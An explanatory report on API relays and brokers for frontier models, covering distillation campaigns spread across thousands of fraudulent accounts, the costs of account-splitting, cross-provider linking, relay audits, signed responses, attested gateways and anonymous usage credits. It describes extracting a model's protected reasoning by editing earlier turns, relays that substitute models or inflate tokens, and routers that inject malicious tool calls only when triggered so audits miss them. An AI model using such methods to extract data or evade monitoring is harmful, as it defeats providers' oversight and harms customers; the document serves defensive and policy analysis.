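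The reply is most convincing for models that only a few organisations can use. In its September report, Anthropic described Chinese developers' attempts to copy several of its generally available models through relays. It had observed no such attempts against Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, though it might have missed some. Still, a relay needs a steady supply of replaceable accounts, and merchants can't open new ones for a model that Anthropic offers only to organisations it chooses.

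## Splitting usage across thousands of accounts

Some relay customers want millions of answers. Anthropic has accused several Chinese AI developers of using relays to collect Claude's answers as training data. Training one model on another's outputs is called distillation. Developers routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper versions, but the leading US companies' terms forbid customers from copying a model this way without permission.

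A usage cap on one key hardly slows such a developer, because the developer can open more accounts. To cap the developer's total use, the provider or broker has to notice that the accounts belong to the same developer.

### What Anthropic reported in February 2026

On 23 February, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of conducting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

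| Company | Exchanges | What it reportedly wanted | What linked the accounts to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, inoffensive replies to politically sensitive questions | Request metadata that led to specific researchers |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Coding, tool use, control of computers, vision | Metadata that matched senior employees' public profiles |
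| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding, tool use | Metadata, infrastructure, and timing that fitted its product plans |

Anthropic said Moonshot used hundreds of accounts and gave no separate figures for the other two companies. It also described a relay network that ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. It didn't say whether the network's accounts were among the 24,000.

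Anthropic noticed MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic launched a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. Keys limited to an older model would have delayed the switch only until MiniMax obtained keys for the new one.

Anthropic expressed "high confidence" in all three attributions, and other companies had seen some of the same activity on their platforms. Outsiders can't check most of this, because Anthropic did not publish the underlying records. None of the three accused companies appears to have replied publicly in detail. In September, the FBI and two other US agencies named six Chinese developers, including these three, in an alert about the practice, according to Exame's *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização* (2026). The alert adds some support for the attributions, although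 the agencies may have relied partly on the US companies' data.

It is also unclear how much the Chinese companies gained. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* (2026) supports sanctions but concedes that the public record doesn't show how central distillation is to any particular lab's work. In *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI*, Fedasiuk (2026) attributes the efficiency of DeepSeek's R1 model mainly to a change in its training method, and expects stopping distillation to slow Chinese progress but not end it. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges were less than 1% of the February total, so they are weak evidence that its models depended on Claude.

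### What splitting costs

Suppose a campaign needs *Q* exchanges, and each account yields *c* exchanges before the provider stops it. If every account needs a new identity that costs *k*, then

**accounts needed = Q ÷ c**

**cost of identities = k × Q ÷ c**

In the February figures, *Q* is 16 million and the number of accounts is 24,000, so *c* is about 667. The cost of an identity is much less certain. The resale example above used $30. The table adds guesses of $1, for a check that a disposable phone number satisfies, and $300, for one that might require a registered company. It also includes cases where each account yields ten times more or less.

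| Exchanges per account | Accounts needed | Cost at $1 each | Cost at $30 each | Cost at $300 each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6,670 | 2,400 | $2,400 | $72,000 | $720,000 |
| 667 | 24,000 | $24,000 | $720,000 | $7.2 million |
| 67 | 240,000 | $240,000 | $7.2 million | $72 million |

For comparison, an answer of 2,000 tokens costs 10 cents at Fable 5's price of $50 per million output tokens, so 16 million such answers would cost $1.6 million. Splitting the usage across accounts would add less than 2% to that bill if each identity cost $1, and 45% if each cost $30. A well-funded developer might still accept the 45% increase.

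The formula probably overstates the cost for a developer that uses a relay, because the relay's other customers share the cost of its accounts. It also assumes that each identity opens only one account. If the same documents can open five accounts, the cost falls by four-fifths.

Anthropic's September report named seven Chinese companies, and its figures show how much the yield per account varies. The numbers below come from Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026), except for the last column, which is calculated by dividing them.

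| Company | Period | Exchanges | Accounts | Exchanges per account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot AI | Ten days | About 300,000 | 5,380 | 56 |
| Zhipu (also called Z.ai) | Ten days | 770,609 | 273 | 2,823 |
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | Over 3,500 | About 43,000 |

Alibaba's alleged campaign was nine times as large as the three February campaigns combined, but apparently used only about 3,500 accounts, roughly a seventh as many. At $30 each, identities for those accounts would have cost $105,000. If Anthropic had stopped each account after 667 exchanges, Alibaba would have needed about 226,000 accounts, at a cost of $6.8 million. The real difference in cost may be smaller, because the 3,500 accounts may be only those in use at the campaign's peak.

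Moonshot's accounts averaged fewer than six exchanges a day. A daily limit low enough to stop them would also stop almost any programmer who uses Claude for work.

### Which controls raise the cost

Identity checks raise *k*. After the February campaigns, Anthropic tightened verification for educational accounts and for its security research and start-up programmes, which fraudsters had exploited most often. Students and small firms therefore have to complete the paperwork, and they may have nobody to handle it.

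Lower caps reduce *c*. A provider could start each new account with a small allowance and raise it over several months. This would hurt an honest start-up that attracts thousands of users in its first week. A developer could get around the initial limit by opening accounts long before needing them.

Faster bans also reduce *c*. At the peak of Alibaba's alleged campaign, 3,500 accounts sent nearly three million exchanges a day, or about 36 an hour each. If Anthropic had banned every account after two hours at that rate, each would have yielded about 71 exchanges. Alibaba would have needed more than two million accounts, costing over $60 million at $30 each. But Alibaba could have sent requests faster before each ban, so a provider would also need an hourly limit.

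Anthropic has since banned some accounts in less than two hours, according to CNN Chile's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de copiar su inteligencia artificial*. That is too little time for staff to ask a customer for an explanation first. Anthropic says its filter wrongly blocks fewer than 0.1% of legitimate requests, but that could still mean nearly 10,000 out of every ten million. It has also charged for some blocked requests since 24 September, so honest customers may occasionally pay for requests that were wrongly blocked.

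A provider can also make each exchange less useful to distillers, who particularly want the reasoning a model writes before its answer. Anthropic encrypts Claude's reasoning, but users could get Claude to print it by editing earlier parts of a conversation. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) estimated that new defences had cut the data distillers obtained by 90 to 99%. A developer would then need 10 to 100 times as many exchanges to collect the same amount, which raises *Q* and therefore the number of accounts.

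This control works even if Anthropic does not know who the customer is. Honest developers must rewrite any software that edits old messages, and Anthropic warns that its stopgap for them can use many more output tokens. The estimate is Anthropic's own, and the company says it has not yet seen a very sophisticated and persistent attempt to defeat the new defences.

OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* reports similar progress in an internal test. Automated attackers recovered protected reasoning in 54.0% of attempts against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards, but in 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra. The test did not measure what real campaigns obtain.

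### Treating many accounts as one

If a provider can tell that 3,500 accounts belong to one customer, it can apply a single cap to all of them. A cap of 1,000 exchanges a day would then limit the customer to 1,000 a day in total instead of 3.5 million. To get more, the customer would have to make some accounts look unrelated to the rest, which is harder than opening more accounts.

Anthropic connected the Alibaba accounts because they all used the same instruction to make Claude write out its reasoning. DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent requests in coordinated bursts. A developer can easily vary its wording by having a language model write thousands of versions of a prompt. Separate payment cards and devices are harder to arrange, and making the accounts' work look unrelated may be harder still, because the developer wants the same kind of data from every account.

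Honest people's accounts can also have things in common. Students use one campus network, a family pays with one card, and a popular programming tool sends the same instructions for all its users. A provider with one million accounts has almost 500 billion pairs to compare. If it wrongly links just one pair in a billion, it makes about 500 false links, and any of them could get someone banned for a stranger's conduct. Requiring several independent signs before closing an account would be safer, with a single weak sign used only as a reason to look further.

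Linking accounts also requires the provider to watch its customers closely. PC Gamer's *Anthropic is loudly complaining about other companies using Claude* cited a social-media user who responded to the February report by saying that Anthropic had in effect announced how easily it could identify its users. A company that can trace an account to a particular researcher in Beijing can probably trace a journalist's account just as easily.

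### Why each broker sees only part of a campaign

Suppose a developer spreads 24,000 accounts evenly over 40 brokers with 100,000 customers each. Each broker has 600 of the accounts, which make up 0.6% of its customers. If each account sends 667 exchanges over several weeks, none stands out by volume. A broker that compares payment details may link some of its own 600 accounts, but it can't tell that another 23,400 exist.

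The provider receives all 16 million prompts and may notice the same wording coming from every broker, but it sees only the brokers' 40 upstream keys. Even if the brokers attach hashed identifiers, each broker would normally produce a different hash for the same person. The provider could cut off all 40 brokers, but four million customers would then lose that access because of one customer's conduct.

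To stop only the campaign, they would have to combine their records, perhaps as follows:

1. The provider finds a suspicious group of requests and tells each broker which of them it forwarded.
2. Each broker looks up the accounts that sent them.
3. The brokers compare coded versions of those accounts' payment and device details.
4. They apply one cap to the accounts that match, or close them.

A plain hash of a card number offers little protection, because someone who knows the card's issuer has at most about a billion numbers to try, and a computer can try them all quickly. The cryptographic matching that Egan and Heim proposed for cloud companies would be safer.

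A broker may also prefer not to look for linked accounts. Its share of the campaign could be 400,000 paid exchanges, and if it closes the accounts, a less careful competitor may get the business. Anthropic said it had turned away trillions of tokens of paid traffic from distillers. It asked other developers and cloud platforms to adopt similar defences because distillers may otherwise move to less protected services (CTB with Zhou Zhou, 2026, *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*). According to CNN Chile, Zhipu switched to an older Claude model and to another company's model when Fable 5's safeguards degraded its attacks.

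### Sharing between competitors

The Straits Times' *US House to weigh penalties on AI model copying by Chinese firms* reported in April 2026 that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had recently started exchanging information to detect distillation, partly through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Anthropic also sends technical indicators to cloud providers and government authorities. Brokers do not appear to have a similar arrangement.

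The exchange remained limited that month because the companies were unsure what antitrust law allowed, according to a Just Security article. US courts usually weigh the benefits of such cooperation against the harm to competition. The article's author expects that sharing the signs of a fraudulent account network would pass this test, but he says each case needs its own analysis and cautious lawyers will slow the sharing down. The institute he works for has asked the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission for guidance like their 2014 statement on sharing cybersecurity information. He would like Congress to add a legal safe harbour afterwards, as it did for cybersecurity in 2015.

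The lawyers' caution reflects a real competition problem. Distillation is partly an offence against the laboratories' commercial interests, and the laboratories would decide who had committed it. If they shared a list of banned customers, a small company that trained a niche model on Claude's answers could lose access to every leading model. Fedasiuk points out that every AI laboratory uses distillation and that any legitimate customer can turn a model's answers into training data. He would therefore punish large-scale fraud but not distillation itself. An analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai treats coordination among the laboratories as a new round of technology controls, driven by American unease about China's open models.

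The labs can reduce this risk by sharing evidence about accounts, such as network addresses and payment patterns, and deciding separately how to act on it. They do not need to share prices or customers' total usage, which would show competitors which customers were worth poaching.

AI companies also have good reason not to share prompts. Anthropic alleges that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly forwarded their own customers' requests to Claude and collected the answers. According to Exame, some of these exchanges contained sensitive information about individuals and multinational companies. The prompts in a fraudulent account can therefore come from people who did nothing wrong and didn't know their requests had reached Anthropic.

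### The White House memo and the threat of sanctions

In a memorandum to the heads of federal departments on 23 April 2026 (NSTM-4), the White House science office accused foreign entities, mainly in China, of using coordinated proxy accounts to extract the abilities of US models on an industrial scale, according to Digital Policy Alert's *White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued memorandum* (2026). The memo imposed no penalties, but under it the government would tell US companies about the tactics and actors involved, help them coordinate, develop best practices with them and "explore" ways to hold foreign actors accountable.

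The day before, the House Foreign Affairs Committee had advanced the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act. It would give the government 180 days to identify the companies responsible, including suppliers of fraudulent account networks, and would require a public list of attackers. Commerce would have to consider adding them to its Entity List, and the president could freeze their US assets. The bill would also create a voluntary, confidential channel for model owners to report attacks to the government. Industry groups worried about the burden on cloud companies, which would have to screen their customers for listed firms and affiliates.

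Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions in July, and the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot of copying Fable. But as of mid-October, the government had not put any of the accused companies on the Entity List over distillation, according to CTB with Zhou Zhou. David Sacks suggested that AI companies' own defences could make government intervention less urgent. A month later, Hansen (2026) still urged Congress to pass the bill in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*.

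The splitting formula leaves out sanctions, which would put a company at risk of losing its US suppliers and assets, not just the price of replacement accounts. That risk depends on how likely the company is to be identified. A broker that closes a suspicious account without keeping or sharing any record of it may stop that account, but it also discards evidence that could link the account to the company behind it.

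## Audits of what relays deliver and report

Providers and regulators often depend on records that the intermediary controls to know who used a model and how much. Researchers have checked intermediaries by buying access from relays and comparing the results with the official service. These tests measure what customers receive rather than what a broker reports to a regulator, but both depend on the same software and operator.

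### Three undocumented relays

Zhang and colleagues, most of them at the CISPA research centre in Germany, examined 2,113 papers with published code from two AI conferences in 2024. They found 92 projects that used a language model through an API, 21 of which used an undocumented relay. By searching public code for the same web addresses, they found 17 such services in 187 research papers. Individuals with no verifiable identity ran 15 of the 17. Four services had closed by the time the researchers wrote up their results, so a regulator requesting their records might have received no response.

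The researchers tested three of the more popular relays in depth in late 2025. Each offered the same eight models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek, which made 24 combinations of relay and model, or "endpoints". Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 83.82% of medical exam questions correctly through Google's own API, but only about 37% through each of the three relays.

The audit used fingerprinting to find out which model was really answering. A program sends each endpoint a fixed set of questions, compares the answers with those of known models, and picks the closest match. At 11 of the 24 endpoints, the closest match was not the advertised model. One relay's GPT-4o mini looked like Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. But two relays that advertised Gemini 2.0 Flash seemed to supply the newer Gemini 2.5 Flash, so a mismatch isn't always a downgrade.

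Zhang and colleagues also tested the method on endpoints they had built themselves, where they knew the true model. It wrongly flagged 3% of honest cases and missed 5% of substitutions. At a 3% false-alarm rate, 24 honest endpoints would produce about one failure, so false alarms alone are unlikely to explain the 11 failures.

The fingerprint is less reliable for identifying which model replaced the advertised one. At two relays, the model sold as GPT-5 matched GLM-4-9B, a small open model, yet it scored only 2 to 8 percentage points below the official GPT-5 on competition mathematics. A model that small should have done far worse. The fingerprint may have indicated the wrong substitute, or the relays may have sent the two tests to different models.

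An endpoint can also pass the fingerprint test but give poor service. Gemini 2.5 Flash passed at all three relays even though its performance on the medical questions collapsed. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the relays used the real model but reduced or switched off its reasoning to save money. The model name in the relay's records would then be accurate, but the customer would not have received what it expected.

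### Twenty relays, tested twice

In October 2026, Wu and colleagues at Queen's University in Canada tested newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, at 20 relays, half of which charged less than the official price. For each model, the researchers chose 25 questions that the official version usually got right and cheaper models usually got wrong. They asked each question five times and compared each relay's accuracy with the official API's.

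The researchers flagged 7 of the 10 cheap relays and 2 of the 10 others for at least one model. If price made no difference, a gap this large would appear about 7% of the time (p = 0.07), which misses the usual 5% standard. The sample also wasn't random, and the researchers had expanded it after seeing pilot results from cheap relays. Zhang and colleagues found no link between price and lost accuracy in their 24 endpoints. A regulator therefore shouldn't assume that a relay charging full price is honest.

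Some differences were very large. One cheap relay's Opus got 41% of its answers right, while the official model got them all right. Other differences may not come from a swapped model. One flagged relay that charged the official price seemed to add instructions meant for a coding assistant, which could change the answers.

The researchers repeated the test 11 to 18 days later on 35 of the original 36 pairs of relay and model. Seven pairs gained or lost a flag. One relay had matched the official Astra in the first round but scored 25 percentage points below it in the second. It sometimes answered a question correctly and at other times claimed that the 2025 Nobel Prize in Literature had not yet been awarded. Some of its traffic may have gone to an older model. A single inspection before licensing would miss such changes.

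A relay that substitutes another model for only some requests can escape even a repeated test. Wu and colleagues simulated a relay that secretly answered some Astra requests with GPT-6 Luna, a cheaper OpenAI model. Their test flagged the relay 4% of the time when Luna supplied a quarter of the answers and 78% of the time when it supplied half.

The researchers also checked whether relays respected restrictions on tool calls, which are a model's instructions to the customer's program to do something, such as run a command. They had disabled tool calls in their requests, but four relays returned a total of 30 in the first round, 24 of them from one relay. The official API returned none, and the relays returned none in the second round. The cause is unclear, but a customer can't be sure that a limit attached to a request will still apply when the request goes through a relay, so the customer's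 own program has to reject calls that it did not allow.

Token counts were a more persistent problem. For identical requests, five relays reported 4,200 to 60,000 more input tokens than the official API. The official count for one question was 36 tokens, while two relays reported 4,416. The relays may have added long hidden instructions or inflated the count. A customer with a cap of one million input tokens could send that question almost 28,000 times by the official count, but only 226 times by the relays' count.

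Six relays let customers check their balance automatically. At all six, the charge matched the reported tokens at the listed price to the cent, including at one of the relays that reported thousands of extra tokens. Checking only the invoice's arithmetic would not have revealed those extra tokens.

### Why the failure rates cannot be pooled

Lin, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways*, tested ten commercial gateways with a tool called GateScope. They trained software to recognise each model's official answers, then asked every gateway 55 questions five times each. For GPT-5, the software recognised 97% of answers from the official model, 97% from the best gateway and 13% from the worst.

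For GPT-4o, eight of the ten gateways charged what their published prices and reported token counts implied. The other two charged 7.6% and 62.8% more than that. One of the eight charged $10.14 for work that cost $2.27 through the official API, because its published prices were much higher.

A fourth study looked for outright attacks. Help Net Security's *Command integrity breaks in the LLM routing layer* reports that researchers examined 28 paid and 400 free "routers", their term for relays and gateways. One paid router and eight free ones inserted malicious code into tool calls. *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet*, a blog post about the same research, adds that 17 free routers used an AWS credential the researchers had planted as bait. Two free routers attacked only when a trigger was present, so an audit that didn't set it off could have missed them.

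| Study | What the researchers tested | What they counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 24 endpoints at three undocumented relays | Endpoints whose fingerprint matched another model | 11 of 24 |
| Wu and colleagues | 20 relays, all with English-language sign-up | Relays whose accuracy differed from the official API's | 9 of 20 |
| Lin and colleagues | GPT-5 at nine of ten commercial gateways | Answers not recognised as GPT-5's | 3% to 87%, depending on the gateway |
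| Study of malicious routers | 428 routers, mostly from Chinese-language sources | Routers that inserted malicious code | 9 of 428 |

These results should not be averaged into one failure rate for relays. The first row is a count of models at only three services, the second and fourth are counts of services, and the third is a count of answers. None of the samples was random, and the models came from different generations. Both Wu and colleagues and Lin and colleagues anonymized the services they tested, so the same relay could appear in both studies.

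These seemingly conflicting results may be compatible. Wu and colleagues found no malicious code in 3,332 answers from their relays. But if one in 28 paid relays inserted such code, a random sample of 20 relays would miss them all about half the time. The harmless test requests might also have failed to trigger an attack.

The studies provide less evidence about brokers with a contract and a known legal owner, which have more to lose if they are caught cheating. But these brokers also control the model names and token counts they report, so a regulator would still need some way to verify that information.

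### Comparing the broker's total with the provider's

The simplest check on a broker's customer records is to compare their sum with the provider's own count for the upstream key.

Suppose a broker has four customers, each with a monthly cap of 35 million tokens. Customer A uses 50 million, and the broker allows it because A pays well. The broker then has to hide the excess from the provider. It could leave 20 million tokens out of its report or record them under the other customers.

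| Customer | True use (millions of tokens) | Report that omits 20 million | Report that moves 20 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 30 | 30 |
| B | 20 | 20 | 25 |
| C | 20 | 20 | 25 |
| D | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| **Total** | **100** | **80** | **100** |
| **Gap from the provider's count** | **0** | **20** | **0** |

The provider would catch the omission immediately, but not the second false report, in which the total is right and every customer is under the cap. The broker could produce such a report with inflated token counts like those Wu and colleagues found. Adding 4,380 tokens to each of about 4,600 requests from B, C and D would account for all 20 million, and those customers would pay for the added tokens.

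Customer B could expose the broker if it saw the report and had kept its own count. But if the broker instead invented a fifth customer and booked the 20 million tokens to it, nobody would complain. To catch that, someone has to check that every customer on the list exists and uses the service.

Comparing totals can also reveal model substitution. If the broker bills its customers for 100 million Opus tokens but serves 15 million of them with a cheaper model from elsewhere, Anthropic will count only 85 million. The auditor would have to get the invoices from the customers, because the broker could hide the substitution by giving the auditor accurate figures instead of the ones it billed.

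Small gaps can have innocent causes. A gateway may answer a repeated question from a saved copy without contacting the provider, or it may retry a request that the provider has already counted. The provider therefore has to tolerate some difference, but a 1% tolerance would let this broker hide a million tokens a month.

### Responses signed by the provider

A provider could make some of this cheating detectable by signing its responses. The signature would cover the answer, the model's name, the token count and a hash of the prompt the provider received. The customer's software would check the signature using the provider's public key. If the relay had changed the answer or used another company's model, the check would fail. If the relay had added hidden instructions, the hash would not match the customer's prompt.

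A signature proves only that the provider vouched for the signed fields. Wu and colleagues point out that signing only the answer doesn't verify the bill, and that signing the token count doesn't prove the provider counted correctly. A signature also doesn't identify the customer. Customer B could use its signed responses to show that it used only 20 million tokens, but customer A would have no reason to hand over the signed responses that add up to its 50 million.

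The provider has to add the signatures, the relay has to pass them on, and the customer has to check them. A relay that translates between two companies' formats would break the signature unless it also sent the original response or kept a verifiable record of its changes. The schemes Wu and colleagues cite are research proposals from 2026, and the ordinary relay services they tested don't support them.

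Providers may also hesitate because signatures would help unauthorised relays, which could then prove to wary customers that they were selling the real Claude.

### Gateways inside attested hardware

Another approach is to prevent the relay's operator from interfering. Some processors can run a program in a sealed area, called an enclave, that the machine's owner can't read or alter. The processor also produces a signed statement, called an attestation, of exactly which program is running. A customer can compare the attestation with the gateway's published code.

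*The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) proposes a gateway of this kind, called AEGIS, that does little more than forward requests. Its program is small, which makes it easier for outsiders to inspect, and the customer's software checks the attestation before sending the prompt. The paper criticises earlier attested gateways for letting customers check only after they have sent their data, and for sealing larger programs that may change the request.

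Attestation proves which program handled the request, as long as the customer trusts the chip's maker. The operator has to install the gateway and the customer's software has to check it, but the provider doesn't have to change anything. This makes the gateway easier to introduce than signed responses, though AEGIS is still a research design.

A broker could also run its usage counter inside the enclave, which would prevent the broker from editing the totals afterwards. The broker could still lie about who held each key. It could also serve favoured customers through a second, ordinary gateway with the same upstream key, but then the provider's total would be higher than the enclave's. Using the enclave and comparing the totals is therefore more effective than doing either alone.

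### Random audits

Without any new technology, auditors can start by buying access like ordinary customers and comparing the relay's answers and token counts with those from the official API, as the researchers did. The relay doesn't have to cooperate, and the tests can be cheap. Wu and colleagues' second round of tests at one low-price relay involved 373 recorded calls and cost $1.20, although they also had to pay for official answers and have people review the results.

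Zhang and colleagues recommend four checks: at least 24 fingerprinting questions, a statistical comparison with official answers, at least three sessions on questions reserved for testing, and a search for the operator's legal registration. They also recommend repeating some of the questions daily or every few thousand requests, because a relay can change models at any time.

Their threshold for response times looks too strict, since it would flag any relay whose times vary by more than 15% of the average. Lin and colleagues measured variation of 35 to 67% for GPT-4o on the official API, so the official API would fail the same test if the two teams' measures are comparable. A fairer rule would compare the relay with the official service at the same time of day.

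Test purchases can't show whether the broker recorded other customers' usage correctly. To check that, the auditor needs the provider's help. The auditor could pick tokens at random from the provider's log, ask the broker which customer sent the request containing each one, and ask that customer to confirm.

In the example above, the broker booked 20% of the tokens to the wrong customers. If the auditor checks 20 tokens, the chance of catching at least one false entry is 1 − 0.8²⁰, or about 99%. This assumes that the broker gives the same answers as in its report and that customers can recognise their own requests. The auditor would learn nothing about the 20 million tokens if it instead picked one of the four customers from the broker's list and asked only whether that customer existed. Sampling from the provider's log is better because the broker can't remove entries from it.

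Random checks are much less likely to catch rare cheating. If the broker misbooked only 0.1% of the tokens, 20 checks would have about a 2% chance of finding any. That detection rate might be acceptable for a spending cap, but not for a model where a few requests could do serious harm.

### Monitoring without keeping customers' data

An auditor who reads requests may also read trade secrets, medical records or legal advice. Anthropic ran into this problem with its 30-day retention rule for Fable 5. It explained in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* that the most sophisticated misuse can be spread across several sessions and accounts, so checking each exchange and then deleting it isn't enough. Many customers in regulated industries found it difficult to use the models under the rule.

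In September 2026, Anthropic announced an alternative called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, and it opened a public test version on 23 November. The system works in four steps:

1. The customer keeps its prompts and answers for 30 days in its own cloud storage, encrypted with its own keys.
2. Automated software scans them for patterns across many requests, including signs that someone has stolen a key.
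3. If the software finds something, it creates a "Safety Case" with the type of harm and the identification numbers of the conversations, but not their text.
4. The customer's security staff read the conversations and report back to Anthropic.

Anthropic also gets an alert but can't see the conversations, according to Metz's *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI*. *Anthropic's Claude Misuse Beta*, by Abdullahi, describes what Anthropic receives as monitoring metadata. On Google Cloud, as on Bedrock, the cloud company runs the safeguards and the data stays within its systems, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (2026).

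This arrangement works well when a key is stolen, because the victim has good reason to investigate honestly. But if a bank's own staff are misusing the model, the bank is investigating itself. Although Anthropic would know that the software had opened a case, it would have to rely on the bank's account of what the conversations contained.

An attacker might also avoid detection by spreading its requests over a long enough period. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* (2026) noted that Anthropic had not said how long a period the software analyses at once. A campaign spread over many customers would also be harder to detect, unless the software could compare data from their separate stores.

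OpenAI is working on the same problem. Willing (2026) reports in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* that OpenAI announced a system called Private Safety Processing in August. Metz reports that OpenAI is testing a way to hide prompts and answers from itself while its models process them.

Brokers could report to providers in much the same way. Anthropic says it is working to support other companies' products that serve eligible customers, and Cognition, which sells software-engineering agents, welcomed the fact that "customer data and identities never leave our side". Under this kind of reporting, Anthropic could learn that one of a broker's customers seemed to be preparing a cyberattack without learning which one. The broker would have to look up the customer and decide whether to cut off its key, even if it was one of the broker's largest.

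## Usage caps that do not require a name

Under Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, customers keep their prompts, but Anthropic still knows who the customers are. For an individual, the name can be the most sensitive part of the record. Cryptographers have worked since the 1980s on credentials that prove someone is entitled to a service without revealing who they are, and several groups now propose using them for AI models. These credentials can enforce a usage cap, but they are poorly suited to rules that require a broker to report on its customers or turn particular people away.

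### Objections to checking identity

Anthropic's ID checks drew more complaints in June 2026. The company's privacy policy lists an image of the user's identity document, the ID number and the date of birth among the data it may collect, according to Biometric Update's *Update on identity, age verification for Claude prompts user pushback*.

A provider that has verified someone's identity can connect their legal name to everything they ask. In a Brave podcast interview, *Your AI Chats Aren’t Private (And How “Unlinkable Inference” Can Help)*, Ken Liu of Stanford and Erik Chi of the University of Michigan, who created the Open Anonymity Project, gave the example of asking where to get antidepressants in Palo Alto. The question is unremarkable if many people could have asked it, but sensitive if the provider knows who did.

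Identity records can also leak, and a leaked face scan can't be revoked, whereas a broker can cancel a stolen access key within moments. ID Tech's *Anthropic Adds ID Verification for Claude Capabilities via Persona* notes that the US Government Accountability Office has warned about the concentration of sensitive identity data with vendors. Consumer privacy advocates have raised similar concerns about AI companies that collect such data from millions of users. In April 2026, Wisconsin's governor vetoed an age-verification bill because of the privacy risks of submitting IDs and biometrics.

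*Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) puts the number of people without an official identification document at around 850 million. Adler and colleagues also warn, after discussions with civil liberties groups and others, that people speak less freely if they fear someone could link their words to them, even if the fear is mistaken. Prompts are usually private, but a dissident who drafts a leaflet with a model's help has the same reason to worry.

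Anthropic says it needs the identity checks to prevent abuse, enforce its policies and meet legal obligations, and that they apply only to "a few use cases", the Free Press Journal reported. Forrester's *Anthropic’s Claude Rolls Out End-User Identity Verification* adds that abuse by cybercriminals is growing and that regulation is on the way. Anthropic has not disclosed what share of users will face a check, so outsiders can't tell how selective the checks are.

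The defence is most convincing when the danger of a request depends on who is asking, as with the grant application on orthopoxviruses. It is weaker for an ordinary usage cap, because the provider needs to know only whether the person has used up the allowance.

### Tokens that a broker signs without reading

OONI's *Probe Security Without Identification* traces single-use anonymous credentials to the blind signature, which David Chaum invented in the 1980s. With a blind signature, a broker signs a token without seeing its serial number, so the broker can't recognise the token later.

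In a toy version with small numbers, the broker publishes 33 and 3 and keeps 7 private. After each calculation, everyone keeps only the remainder from dividing by 33.

1. The customer's software picks a serial number, 8, and a random blinding number, 13. It calculates 8 × 13³, which leaves 20, and sends the 20 to the broker.
2. The broker takes payment and signs by calculating 20⁷, which leaves 26. It sends back the 26.
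3. The software divides 26 by 13 to remove the blinding. The result, 2, is a valid signature on the serial number 8.
4. Later, the software sends the provider a prompt with the numbers 8 and 2. The provider checks that 2³ = 8 and that nobody has already spent serial number 8.

The broker saw 20 and 26, while the provider sees 8 and 2. Even if they share these numbers, they can't match the two pairs, because a customer with serial number 5 and blinding number 16 would also have sent the broker a 20. Real systems use numbers hundreds of digits long and scramble the serial number first, so that nobody can invent a valid pair.

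Privacy Pass is a set of internet specifications built on this idea. *The Privacy Pass Architecture* (Davidson, Iyengar and Wood, 2024) explains that the system was first meant to limit abusive traffic from anonymity services such as Tor. A visitor solves one puzzle to show they are probably human, then receives several tokens to use later instead of solving more puzzles. Chainbound's *Private API Credits* proposes a similar replacement for permanent API keys. A customer would buy credits under a normal account, but the provider could not connect later requests to that account.

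The broker and provider can still guess which customer used a token if the customer buys it and spends it a second later from the same network address. Davidson and colleagues therefore recommend separating purchase from use in time, or hiding the network address. A dishonest broker could also identify a customer by signing that customer's tokens with a special key, so customers need a way to check that they all see the same public key.

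Adding a scope to a token makes its holder easier to identify. Suppose 100,000 customers hold tokens that specify one of four models, one of 30 expiry dates and one of five regions. That makes 600 combinations, so if customers are spread evenly, each customer is hidden among only about 167 people. A broker that wants both narrow scope and anonymity has to limit its tokens to a few standard types.

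### Anonymous credits with a deposit

A token with a fixed value suits a website visit better than a model's answer, because the cost of an answer depends on its length. In February 2026, Davide Crapis, who leads AI work at the Ethereum Foundation, and Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin published *ZK API Usage Credits*, which proposes a scheme that handles variable costs. Ethereum is a blockchain on which programs called smart contracts can hold money and pay it out under fixed rules.

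A customer chooses a secret number and deposits money in a smart contract. The deposit entitles the customer to a series of numbered tickets, one per request. With each request, the customer's software sends a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Here the statement is that the sender is one of the depositors and has enough money left:

**number of requests so far, including this one × maximum cost per request ≤ deposit + refunds**

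If the deposit is $10 and no request can cost more than 50 cents, the customer can initially prove enough funds for 20 requests. If each request turns out to cost 10 cents, the provider issues a signed refund of 40 cents each time, and the deposit covers 96 requests. The remaining 40 cents is less than the 50 cents needed to make another. This works much like the hold that enforces an exact cap at a gateway, but the provider never learns the customer's balance.

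The customer must also be unable to use a ticket twice. Crapis and Buterin prevent this with a rate-limiting nullifier, which is based on a straight line:

**y = s + a × x**

The customer's secret is *s*. The slope *a* is calculated from *s* and the ticket number, so each ticket has its own fixed slope. *x* is calculated from the prompt. Each request reveals *x* and *y*, but not *s* or *a*.

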